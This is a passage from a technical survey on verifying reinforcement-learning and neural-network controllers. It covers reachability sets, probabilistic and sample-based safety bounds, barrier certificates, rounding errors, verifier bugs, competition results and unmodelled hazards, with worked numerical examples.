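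Penalising only the set of actions increased training time by 58% to 85%. A second version, which also passes sets through the network that estimates future rewards, took about four to five times as long as standard training. The more robust controllers were also more cautious, and one quadrotor reached its goal more slowly. Wendl and colleagues use known equations for the dynamics, so their bound on reward has no statistical part. But existing tools could not handle the MuJoCo robots, so Wendl and colleagues show robustness for Hopper only in simulation. CAROL gets a certificate for Hopper by verifying the controller against a learned model of the robot.

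According to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), training that penalises risk generally improves the certified bound, especially under strong perturbations, but too much risk aversion can worsen the bound.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) penalises the total width of the computed sets over many steps. Its controllers learn by imitating an existing controller, not from rewards. Large sets early in training make the gradients unstable, so the method starts with one step and gradually extends the horizon. It reduces the initial uncertainty over the same period, whereas CAROL increases it. The sets became much tighter with a slight loss of accuracy.

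Long horizons remain difficult. When Shen and Chou extended the quadrotor runs to as much as five times the original length, the computed sets became infinitely large in 42% of cases. Splitting the initial states reduced this to 24%.

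## What a yes-or-no verdict does not say about probability

Tighter sets make more proofs succeed, but they still show only which states are possible, not how likely each one is. A state that the loop enters once in a million years counts the same as one it enters every minute.

Suppose two controllers can fail independently at each step, one with probability one in a million and the other with probability 1%. The first fails at least once in 10,000 steps with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. The second fails at least once in just 100 steps with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Both can enter the unsafe set, so a sound qualitative method cannot answer "yes" for either, and its answer does not show which is more likely to fail.

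### Noise without a limit

Engineers often model sensor noise with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which has no largest possible error. A verifier that allowed every possible error would have to cover cases where a car misreads the gap ahead by a kilometre, and it could prove almost nothing. Engineers therefore have to limit the noise to a fixed range, for example four standard deviations.

With one sensor, an error exceeds this cut with a probability of about 0.0063% per step. Over 1,000 independent steps, the probability that at least one error does so is about 6%. The proof covers all the other runs, so it shows that the system stays safe for 1,000 steps with a probability of at least 94%. More generally, if q is the probability that the noise leaves the assumed set in one step, then

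P(safe for T steps) ≥ (1 − q)ᵀ

| Cut, in standard deviations | Bound for 1,000 steps | Bound for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | almost 0% |
| 4 | 94% | 53% |
| 5 | 99.94% | 99.4% |

This bound is crude because it counts every run with an excessive error as a crash, though most such runs probably end safely. A wider error cutoff improves the bound but enlarges the computed sets, which makes the proof more likely to fail. Over unlimited time, the bound is zero for any cutoff.

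### On every run, or with probability one

Suppose a robot tries to pick up a cup. Each attempt succeeds with probability one half, and the robot tries again after every failure. The formula AF(goal) is false for this robot, because on one path in the graph it fails forever. But the probability of 20 failures in a row is below one in a million, and the probability of failing forever is zero, so the robot reaches its goal with probability one, or "almost surely".

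The endless path is a genuine counterexample to AF(goal), so splitting cells will not remove it. A checker has to prove instead that the robot reaches the goal almost surely, which is easy for a finite graph with fixed probabilities. This property holds if, from every state the robot can enter before the goal, some path of possible steps leads to the goal. The check requires knowing which steps have a positive probability, but not how large the probabilities are, so a robot that succeeds once in a thousand attempts also passes.

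For safety properties, the two notions are much closer. A violation is a finite path, and in a finite graph it has a positive probability if each of its steps does. On a continuous state space, a violation can be possible but have probability zero, for example if a car crashes only when the sensor error is exactly 5 centimetres. This cannot happen if the closed loop is continuous, the unsafe set does not include its own boundary, and every small neighbourhood of an allowed error has a positive probability. Under these conditions, the allowed error sequences close enough to one that causes a crash also cause a crash, and together they have a positive probability.

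### Bounds from an expected value

Zhi and colleagues built UniQQ, a tool that first tries a qualitative proof and, if that fails, computes bounds on the probability of safety. Random noise δ disturbs the observation, so the next state is s′ = f(s, π(s + δ)). For either kind of proof, UniQQ trains a neural network B as a barrier certificate.

In the qualitative case, B must be at most 0 in the initial states and positive in the unsafe states. For some λ between 0 and 1, with λ above 0, every state and every possible noise value must satisfy

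B(s′) ≤ (1 − λ)·B(s)

A run that starts with a value of at most 0 therefore never reaches a positive value. Zhi and colleagues call this almost-sure safety, but the condition ensures that no run has a violation.

For a bound on the probability, the conditions are weaker:

- B(s) ≥ 0 in every state.
- B(s) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
- E[B(s′)] ≤ B(s) in every other state, where E is the average over the noise.

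Some noise values may now raise B if others lower it enough. Under these conditions, a run from s₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(s₀).

To see why, we freeze each run as soon as it enters the unsafe set. The average of B over all runs then never rises, because frozen runs keep their value and the values of the others do not rise on average. After t steps the average is therefore at most B(s₀). If pₜ is the probability that a run has entered the unsafe set by then, the average is also at least pₜ, because those runs have values of at least 1 and all others have values of at least 0. Hence pₜ ≤ B(s₀) for every t. Zhi and colleagues derive this from Ville's inequality, a general theorem of this kind.

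As an example, suppose the gap between two cars is a whole number of metres. At each step, it grows by one metre with probability 2/3 and shrinks by one metre with probability 1/3. A gap of 0 is a crash. The function B(n) = (1/2)ⁿ is 1 at a gap of 0, and its expected value after one step is

(2/3)·(1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ + (1/3)·(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/3 + 2/3)·(1/2)ⁿ = (1/2)ⁿ

If the cars start 5 metres apart, they therefore crash with a probability of at most 1/32, or about 3%. If they start 20 metres apart, the probability is below one in a million. No qualitative proof exists for either starting gap, because the gap could shrink at every step.

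If failure is certain in the long run, the best bound for unlimited time is zero. For a limited number of steps, Zhi and colleagues let the expected value of B rise by up to c per step, which gives

P(safe for T steps) ≥ 1 − B(s₀) − cT

For the two controllers at the start of this section, B can be 0 in safe states and 1 in unsafe ones, so c is the failure probability per step. The formula gives 99% for the first controller over 10,000 steps, which is nearly exact. For the second, it gives 0% over 100 steps, but the true value is 37%.

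They also present an exponential bound that should be better over long periods, but the published theorem is false. Its conditions allow a lower bound of almost 99% for the second controller over 100 steps. The proof applies a condition to runs that have already entered the unsafe set, where the theorem does not require that condition to hold. With a suitable extra condition, the formula gives the exact value, 37%.

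Two of the upper bounds have errors as well. The printed conditions for the unlimited-time bound require B to grow on average until the run enters the unsafe set, but also to be lower there than at the start, so no function can satisfy them. The linear upper bound for limited time can be too low. For a system that fails with probability 10% per step, it puts the probability of surviving 20 steps at no more than 0, but the true probability is 12%.

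The lower bounds derived above are correct, but UniQQ also has to check that a trained network meets their conditions. The printed formula for the expected value weights small regions of noise by their volume instead of their probability. If the noise has a narrow range, this makes the expected value far too small. The program may use correct versions of these formulas.

### UniQQ on four systems

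Zhi and colleagues tested UniQQ on cart-pole, a pendulum, Tora and B1. The noise was uniform between −r and r in each state variable. The table gives the values of r for each result of the qualitative check.

| System | Proved with the basic conditions | Proved only with the two-step conditions | Unknown, with failed simulation runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 (207 failures) |
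| Pendulum | 0 | none | 0.01 (675), 0.03 (720) |
| Tora | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 (1,113) |
| B1 | 0, 0.1 | none | 0.2 (43) |

The two-step conditions are an instance of k-induction with k = 2. For the qualitative proof, B must be at or below 0 only if it was at or below 0 in the two preceding states. For the probability bound, the expected value of B may rise by up to c in one step but must not rise over two. The guaranteed probability is 1 − 2B(s₀) − c. Finding these certificates took 25% less time on average, but the bounds were looser. The search took about 4 to 48 minutes, depending on the system and the type of bound.

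A certificate can meet all the conditions and still give a useless bound such as 0%. Zhi and colleagues therefore added a term based on simulation results to the training loss. If 98% of simulated runs from some state stay safe but the certificate guarantees only 60%, the loss increases by the difference, 0.38. The simulations are used only in training, so they cannot make an invalid certificate pass the final check. According to their results section, the added term tightened the lower bounds by 47.5% on average and the upper bounds by 31.7%, although their introduction gives 47.5% as the maximum.

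The published bounds enclose the simulated probabilities of safety, but they are averages over 10,000 random initial states, so a few much riskier states may go unnoticed.

### Probabilities on a graph of boxes

Another way to bound the risk is to attach probabilities to the arrows of an abstract graph. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) does this for controllers whose hardware sometimes malfunctions. In the paper's experiments, actions are "sticky", meaning that the system carries out an action twice in one time step with probability 0.2.

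The MOSAIC algorithm divides the states into boxes and splits each box into parts in which the network always chooses the same action. This produces a Markov decision process, a graph in which each state has one or more choices and each choice leads to successor states with known probabilities. Here each state is a box, and each choice represents which part of the box contains the real state. The model checker PRISM computes the highest probability of failure within k steps over all possible choices, which is an upper bound for every real state in the starting box.

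Suppose the controller brakes in the left half of a box and accelerates in the right half. The system fails from the left half if the action sticks, and never fails from the right half. The upper bound on the failure probability for the whole box is 0.2. If MOSAIC splits the box, the bound stays at 0.2 for the left half and drops to 0 for the right.

Bacci and Parker computed such bounds for a pendulum and for cart-pole over only seven time steps, although the controllers had trained on episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The computation took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for cart-pole. The pendulum's graph had about 225,000 states after 50 refinements. For part of the initial region, the bound was zero, which is also a qualitative proof for those seven steps.

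In 2022, Bacci and Parker extended the method to controllers that choose their actions at random. The network outputs a probability for each action, and these probabilities vary within a box. In one box, the controller might brake with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. So each arrow of the graph is labelled with an interval of probabilities, and the model checker uses the worst value in each interval. If an interval is too wide, the program splits the box.

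To find the intervals, the program uses mixed-integer programming to bound the network's scores, then converts those bounds into bounds on probabilities. The printed conversion formula is wrong. When two actions both have a score of 0, it gives an upper bound of 27% for each, although the controller chooses each with probability 50%. If the program used this formula, its bounds on the probability of failure would be unreliable.

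The number of boxes grows quickly, so Bacci and Parker also tried a shortcut that merges a new set of states into an earlier one that contains it. These are some of their results:

| Task | Steps | Shape | Merging | Failure probability at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, large initial region | 20 | boxes | yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball, large initial region | 20 | boxes | no | 0.006 | 91 min |
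| Bouncing ball, large initial region | 20 | octagons | yes | 0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | boxes | yes | 0.084 | 85 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | no | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | boxes | no | 0.057 | 69 min |

An upper bound on the failure probability can be as inconclusive as "not shown". For the bouncing ball, the analysis with merged boxes gives a bound of 63%, but the analysis with octagons proves that the same ball never fails in those 20 steps. Bacci and Parker compute no lower bound, so a high upper bound may come entirely from the approximation.

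A low probability over a short period can also be misleading. In the cruise-control task, the initial gap can be as small as 3 metres, with ego closing it at 4 metres per second. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, as in the 2021 cruise-control study, the cars can collide within seven steps only if ego accelerates almost throughout. But even if ego brakes fully, at 1 m/s², they collide after 0.84 seconds. The bound of 3.1% for seven steps is therefore consistent with a crash being certain by the ninth. Bacci and Parker write that the periods they report were typically the longest they could check within three hours.

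### How large the unsafe set is, and how often a run enters it

Given a set of inputs and a definition of an unsafe output, some tools compute the part of the set for which the controller's output is unsafe. Marzari and colleagues call this enumeration. An exact answer may consist of a huge number of small polyhedra, and computing it is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all solutions of a logical formula.

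Approximate tools are much faster than the exact method. For VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the exact method took 6,352 seconds. RF-ProVe found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%, and PREMAP found 90.8% in 12.8 seconds without error. For cart-pole and a lunar lander, the approximate tools found only 75% to 77% of the region. On a harder flight task, Dubin's rejoin, PREMAP found 79% in 11 minutes and RF-ProVe found 90% in about one minute.

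Marzari and colleagues suggest estimating the remaining risk from either the size or the probability mass of the unsafe region, but the two can differ enormously. Suppose a cruise controller makes mistakes only when the gap to the car ahead is between 24.9 and 25.1 metres, which is 0.1% of a possible range of 0 to 200 metres. If the controller brings the gap towards 25 metres, nearly every trip enters this region and stays there. Another controller might make mistakes at all gaps above 100 metres, half the range, but never let the gap grow that large.

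Converting the size of the unsafe region into a probability requires knowing how often the closed loop visits each state. That frequency depends on the dynamics and the controller, so retraining can change the risk even if the unsafe region stays the same. An unsafe decision also does not always lead to a crash. Marzari and colleagues list the probability of rare events over long periods as an open problem.

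### Guarantees from samples

An engineer who cannot compute a controller's failure probability can still estimate it from independent runs. A controller that fails with probability p on each run has probability (1 − p)ᴺ of completing N runs without failing. For N = 1,000 and p = 0.7%, this is less than one in a thousand. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the engineer can therefore state with 99.9% confidence that p is below 0.7%. The confidence applies to the procedure, meaning that if many engineers drew conclusions this way, at most one in a thousand would be wrong.

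The 1,000 clean runs of Prebet and colleagues' highway controller therefore support a crash probability below 0.7%, but only for starting states drawn in the same way. They would have needed about 6.9 million clean runs to show, at the same confidence, that the probability is below one in a million.

Sampling also works without equations for the environment. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) used 1,000 runs to bound the probability that a controller violates its safety constraints, at a confidence level of 99.9%. They then trained the controller further, starting from states that often led into regions of uncertain safety. The bounds narrowed from 21–48% to 10–15% for cart-pole, and from 11–41% to 9–18% for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With continued ordinary training instead, the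 bounds were much wider, at 21–43% for cart-pole and 20–45% for Ant.

These guarantees assume that runs in use follow the same distribution as the sampled runs. Prashant and Easwaran also compute their bounds from a formula that is missing a term. With one adjustable parameter and no observed violations, the formula gives a violation probability of zero for any number of runs, whereas the theorem it is based on correctly gives 0.7% for 1,000 runs.

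The search for a barrier certificate can also use samples. In the scenario approach, the certificate has to meet its conditions only for sampled disturbances rather than for every disturbance, and a theorem limits how often it fails for new ones. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the result as two nested layers of probability: with high confidence, the probability of a violation is low. The survey notes that this remaining probability may be undesirable in safety-critical applications.

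There can even be a third layer. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) samples states as well as disturbances. With confidence 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − α₁ of the states, measured by the sampling distribution, remain safe for one step with a probability of at least 1 − α₂. The required number of samples is

N ≥ (2 / (α₁α₂))·(ln(1/δ) + m + 1)

where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in the certificate. For α₁ = α₂ = 1%, δ = 10⁻⁶ and m = 20, this is almost 700,000 samples, for a guarantee about a single step.

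The number of samples needed does not depend directly on the number of state variables, which is the main advantage of sampling for large systems. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) compares a sampled certificate with one whose conditions are guaranteed by proved bounds. The sampled version scales better, but it could still be wrong in some set of states.

### Proofs for unknown noise

The probabilistic bounds of Zhi and colleagues require a known noise distribution. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out that such methods can fail if the assumed distribution is wrong, while worst-case methods are often too cautious. Wu and colleagues instead use samples of the noise to estimate the probability that a system stays safe for a limited time.

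A guarantee of safety over unlimited time requires a qualitative proof. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) consider a system with continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and independent disturbances from a closed and bounded set. They assume that every neighbourhood of a possible disturbance has positive probability. They prove that the system can stay safe forever with positive probability, from at least one starting state, exactly when the safe set contains a robust invariant. This is a non-empty set of states that no allowed disturbance can make the system leave.

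If no such invariant exists, then from every starting state, some sequence of disturbances leads out of the safe set. Similar sequences do too, so the system has a positive probability of leaving. Because the safe set is closed and bounded, there are a number of steps N and a probability p > 0 such that, from any starting state, the system leaves within N steps with probability at least p. The probability that it stays in the safe set for kN steps is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

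The example with the randomly changing gap is consistent with this theorem because its safe set has no upper limit. If the gap also had to stay below 100 metres, it would eventually leave the permitted range with probability one.

Wu and colleagues turn the theorem into a two-step method. They first compute a robust invariant, which requires only the dynamics and the set of possible disturbances. They then use samples to find starting states from which the system probably reaches this invariant within K steps without leaving the safe set. If they use at least (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + m) samples, the probability of staying safe forever from these states is at least (1 − ε)ᴷ, with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 1%, δ = 10⁻⁶, m = 20 and K = 10, this lower bound is about 90% and requires about 6,800 samples. From states inside the invariant, the probability is one. Their implementation handles polynomial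 dynamics.

A qualitative "yes" holds for every distribution on the assumed set of disturbances, whether or not the disturbances are independent. Probabilities, however, can depend heavily on independence. In the earlier example of a distance sensor with errors of up to 5 centimetres, the errors were independent, so fifty readings in a row that were more than 4 centimetres too long had a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰. If the error instead comes from the way a mechanic mounted the sensor, and so stays the same throughout a trip, that probability is one in ten. A bound that assumes independent errors can be badly wrong for this car, whereas a qualitative proof for errors of up to 5 centimetres covers both cases.

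## What the proofs assume about dynamics, arithmetic and size

A qualitative proof requires equations for the system's dynamics but no probabilities, and its result holds only for those equations. The result carries over to a real car if the equations describe the car well enough and both the verifier and the car's computer calculate correctly. The system must also be small enough for the verifier to finish checking it.

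### A braking distance with the wrong friction

A car that brakes as hard as it can from speed v on a level road stops after a distance of

d = v²/(2μg)

where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road. For v = 20 m/s and μ = 0.8, the distance is 25.5 metres. A verifier could therefore prove that a controller that brakes fully 26 metres before an obstacle never hits it. If the real friction coefficient is 0.75, the car needs 27.2 metres and hits the obstacle at about 15 km/h. The proof contains no mistake, but one of its numbers was off by 6%.

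Replacing the number with a range fixes this. If μ can be anywhere between 0.7 and 0.8, the car stops after 25.5 to 29.1 metres, and the proof works for a controller that brakes at 29.2 metres. The result is coarser, because the verifier now rejects a controller that brakes at 27.5 metres, which is enough for the real road. Extending the range to wet roads with μ = 0.4 raises the required distance to 51 metres, even on dry days.

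### Timing and pilots

A verdict can also depend on whether the modelled controller updates at intervals or continuously. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results of an annual competition for tools that verify control loops with neural networks. In one benchmark, a pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. Three tools proved this property for a controller that updates its torque every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies. A fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously. With the same network, it found a run in which the angle is still outside the range after 0.5 seconds.

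Another benchmark is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises the pilot once per second. The specification covers every acceleration the pilot might choose in response, but the tools checked only fixed strategies. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety when the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation when the pilot always chooses the one that brings it closer to the other aircraft.

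In a third benchmark, a small unknown error affects a vehicle's acceleration. JuliaReach models this error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes during the run.

### Learned equations

If a system's equations are unknown, a verifier can use a model learned from data. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, trained a neural network to predict how a system's state changes. From the network's errors on held-out data, they estimated, with high confidence, a range for the error in each state variable. Their verifier treats the model error as a disturbance that an opponent can choose from this range at every moment.

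The method computes all states the loop can enter within a time limit. If any of these states is unsafe, the method works backwards from the obstacles to find the starting states that lead to a collision. In simulations of a ground robot and a drone, both controllers failed the check, although their training had penalised collisions. Only part of each starting region was unsafe, so Gupta and Hwang suggest that an operator could still use such a controller from the other starting states.

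This guarantee requires the error range to hold in every state the loop can enter. Held-out data cannot establish that, because the controller may steer the system into states that the data do not cover. CAROL also measured its model's error on recorded data, so it has the same limitation.

A proved bound also requires a limit on how much the error can change between data points. Suppose a model has one input, with a data point every 0.1 units and measured errors of at most 0.02. Per unit of input, the model's output changes by at most 3 and the real system's by at most 2. Every input is within 0.05 of a data point, so the error is at most

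0.02 + (3 + 2)·0.05 = 0.27

This is more than 13 times the largest measured error. A program can compute the limit of 3 from the network's weights, but the limit of 2 is an assumption about the unknown system. Denser data would tighten the bound, but the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

A correct bound can become outdated when tyres wear or the weather changes. Marzari and colleagues list such changes among the open challenges. They also leave open whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the closed loop or to a set of possible environments.

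### Rounding in the controller

Most proofs treat a network's weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers round them. Single precision, the standard 32-bit number format, cannot represent 16,777,217, so a computer that calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. The order in which a computer adds up a neuron's inputs can depend on its hardware and software, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines. The differences are usually tiny, but if the scores for braking and accelerating are almost equal, the controller may brake on one machine and accelerate on another.

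Many verifiers round outward, meaning they round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the left-to-right calculation, the sum lies between the neighbouring numbers 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so the final interval is [0, 2], which contains both possible results. If the verifier subtracts first, it doesn't need to round, and the interval contains only 1. A controller that adds from left to right then outputs 0, which is outside the proved interval. Outward rounding therefore keeps a proof sound for the real-number network, but the network in the car may compute a different result.

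Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that the usual methods of bound propagation have this weakness. They also built five image classifiers. The behaviour of two depends on the precision of the calculation, and that of the other three on the order of addition. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. For the precision test, they gave each configuration the network that misbehaves at a precision the verifier does not use:

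| What the network's behaviour depends on | Configurations that missed the problem |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues ran the hardest network in eight hardware and software environments and it never misbehaved, so the failures in the last row concern possible outputs that nobody observed. They designed all five networks to mislead verifiers, so the results do not show how often rounding invalidates a proof for an ordinary controller. The results matter most if a controller's supplier might be dishonest. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already demonstrated rounding failures in two verifiers.

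According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if the controller's computer always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding error. With such a limit, a verifier can treat rounding as one more disturbance. For example, if each action's score can be wrong by up to 0.001, the verifier has to follow both actions whenever their scores differ by 0.002 or less.

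The circuit controllers of Kresse and colleagues avoid the problem because they compute with bits and lookup tables. Their proofs still depend on bounds for the dynamics, which the researchers derived with help from generative AI tools and then reviewed themselves.

### Bugs in the verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming error. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to look for such errors. They trained 26 networks to give a wrong output at chosen points and correct outputs nearby, then kept 206 of these points, which strong automated searches for counterexamples had failed to find. Any verifier that reports "verified" for one of these cases has a bug.

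| Verifier | False proofs | Cases it could handle |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the inputs | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

A count of zero false proofs does not establish that a verifier is sound, because a tool that often runs out of time produces few proofs that could be false. All the false proofs were on five of the 26 networks, and none were on plain fully connected networks, the type most common in controllers.

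α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same two networks because both use a library called auto_LiRPA. It mishandled average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image with their averages, and its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to an external solver. Two verifiers that agree are therefore weak evidence if they share code. CROWN-Reach, one of the tools in the control-loop competition, also uses auto_LiRPA, although small controllers rarely contain pooling layers.

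A separate annual competition covers networks in isolation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. But the organisers usually don't know the correct answers. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, so a false proof earns full points if nobody finds one. Benchmarks with planted counterexamples, such as SoundnessBench, help expose false proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports results on a new version of SoundnessBench, where tools found violations in many cases, often within 30 seconds.

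Some verifiers produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. In the toy cruise controller, accelerating requires y ≥ 2.5, but y is at most 2. The checker only has to add the two inequalities to get 2 ≥ 2.5, which is false. Finding the right inequalities can take hours, but checking them is quick and can use exact fractions. Zhou and colleagues point out that producing such proofs is tied to particular verifiers. Checking the proof also doesn't help if the equations are wrong or the deployed network rounds differently. In Trainify, a checker would also need certified bounds on the dynamics instead of a general numerical optimiser's results.

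### How large a system can be

The twelve benchmarks of the 2026 control-loop competition have between two and twelve state variables. No network has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. The runs last from 0.4 to 40 seconds, or between 10 and 500 controller decisions. The benchmarks comprise 23 separate cases, with these results:

| Tool | Proved | Violation found | Unknown | No result listed |
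|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 17 |

One of the two violations immrax reported is doubtful, because the accompanying text describes the same case as verified. Together, the tools settled every case except cart-pole and the docking spacecraft. CORA's proof for cart-pole covers 40% of the required starting range in each of the four variables, which is less than 3% of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that cart-pole is difficult because of its frequent control decisions.

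The difficulty of docking has been attributed to its nonlinear speed limit. A very thin safety margin probably also contributes. At the closest starting point, the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 metres per second, just under the limit of 0.403. JuliaReach proved the property for starting velocities restricted to half the required range.

The outcomes hardly changed from 2025, although JuliaReach became considerably faster. The competition also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. Sasaki and colleagues mention it as the training method only for docking and a navigation task, and several other controllers learned by imitating an existing one.

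Methods that divide the whole state space into cells reach their limit sooner, because each interval on one axis can combine with every interval on the others. With 100 intervals per axis, n state variables give 100ⁿ cells:

| State variables | Cells | Time at a million cells per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 100 seconds |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | about 317 years |

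Gupta and Hwang's method has the same exponential growth. They considered the method sufficient because their software had handled ten state variables and they thought most physical systems need no more.

A quadrotor drone has twelve state variables, which would give 10²⁴ cells. Two tools nevertheless proved its specification by following only the states that the drone can reach from its starting region. No tool had settled this specification in the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues. CROWN-Reach split four of the variables to divide the starting region into 1,024 boxes, and took 58 minutes. CORA took 33 seconds using polynomial zonotopes, which are zonotopes with curved boundaries.

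Marzari and colleagues attribute the lack of standardized benchmarks for multi-step verification to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements over time. The competition provides shared problems, but their specifications are in plain text rather than a shared format. One specification contradicts itself, because it requires a rotating body to avoid a certain region but gives the goal as showing that this requirement fails. Three tools proved that the body avoids the region.

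### Hazards nobody wrote down

Manganaris and colleagues write that "as desired" is ambiguous until someone defines the desired behaviour in a formal model. A precise definition can still omit something important. The quadrotor's specification requires the drone to reach a height of about one metre and stay there, but doesn't restrict its horizontal position. A drone that held its height while drifting into a wall would satisfy the specification.

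In the competition's cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead slows down moderately, and the controller must keep a safe distance for five seconds. A proof does not cover an emergency stop, a car that cuts in from the next lane, or a driver behind who cannot brake in time. Someone who knows traffic has to notice these omissions, because better arithmetic or a more powerful verifier would not reveal them.

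### Checking the assumptions on the road

Defenders of formal verification can reply that tests depend on assumptions too. A simulator also uses a friction coefficient, but a report of 1,000 runs without failures may omit it. A proof's assumptions have to be explicit, so an engineer can question each one before the system is used.

A computer can also monitor many of these assumptions while the system runs. After each step, it compares the measured state with the predicted one and checks whether the difference lies within the assumed disturbance set, allowing for sensor error. If the proof is correct, the car cannot violate the specification unless an assumption fails first. In the braking example, full braking should decelerate the car at between 6.9 and 7.8 m/s². A measured value of 4.9 m/s² implies a friction coefficient of about 0.5, which is outside the assumed range.

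The warning may come too late, because the car can detect low friction only when it brakes hard. At 20 m/s and 29.2 metres from an obstacle, it can no longer stop in time. If it had detected the low friction earlier, it could have slowed to 16.9 m/s by that point and stopped before the obstacle. A monitor therefore needs early evidence and a fallback proved safe under weaker assumptions.

Some systems use a barrier certificate at run time to reject unsafe actions. Marzari and colleagues caution that this shifts the burden of verification to the certificate and adds modelling assumptions.
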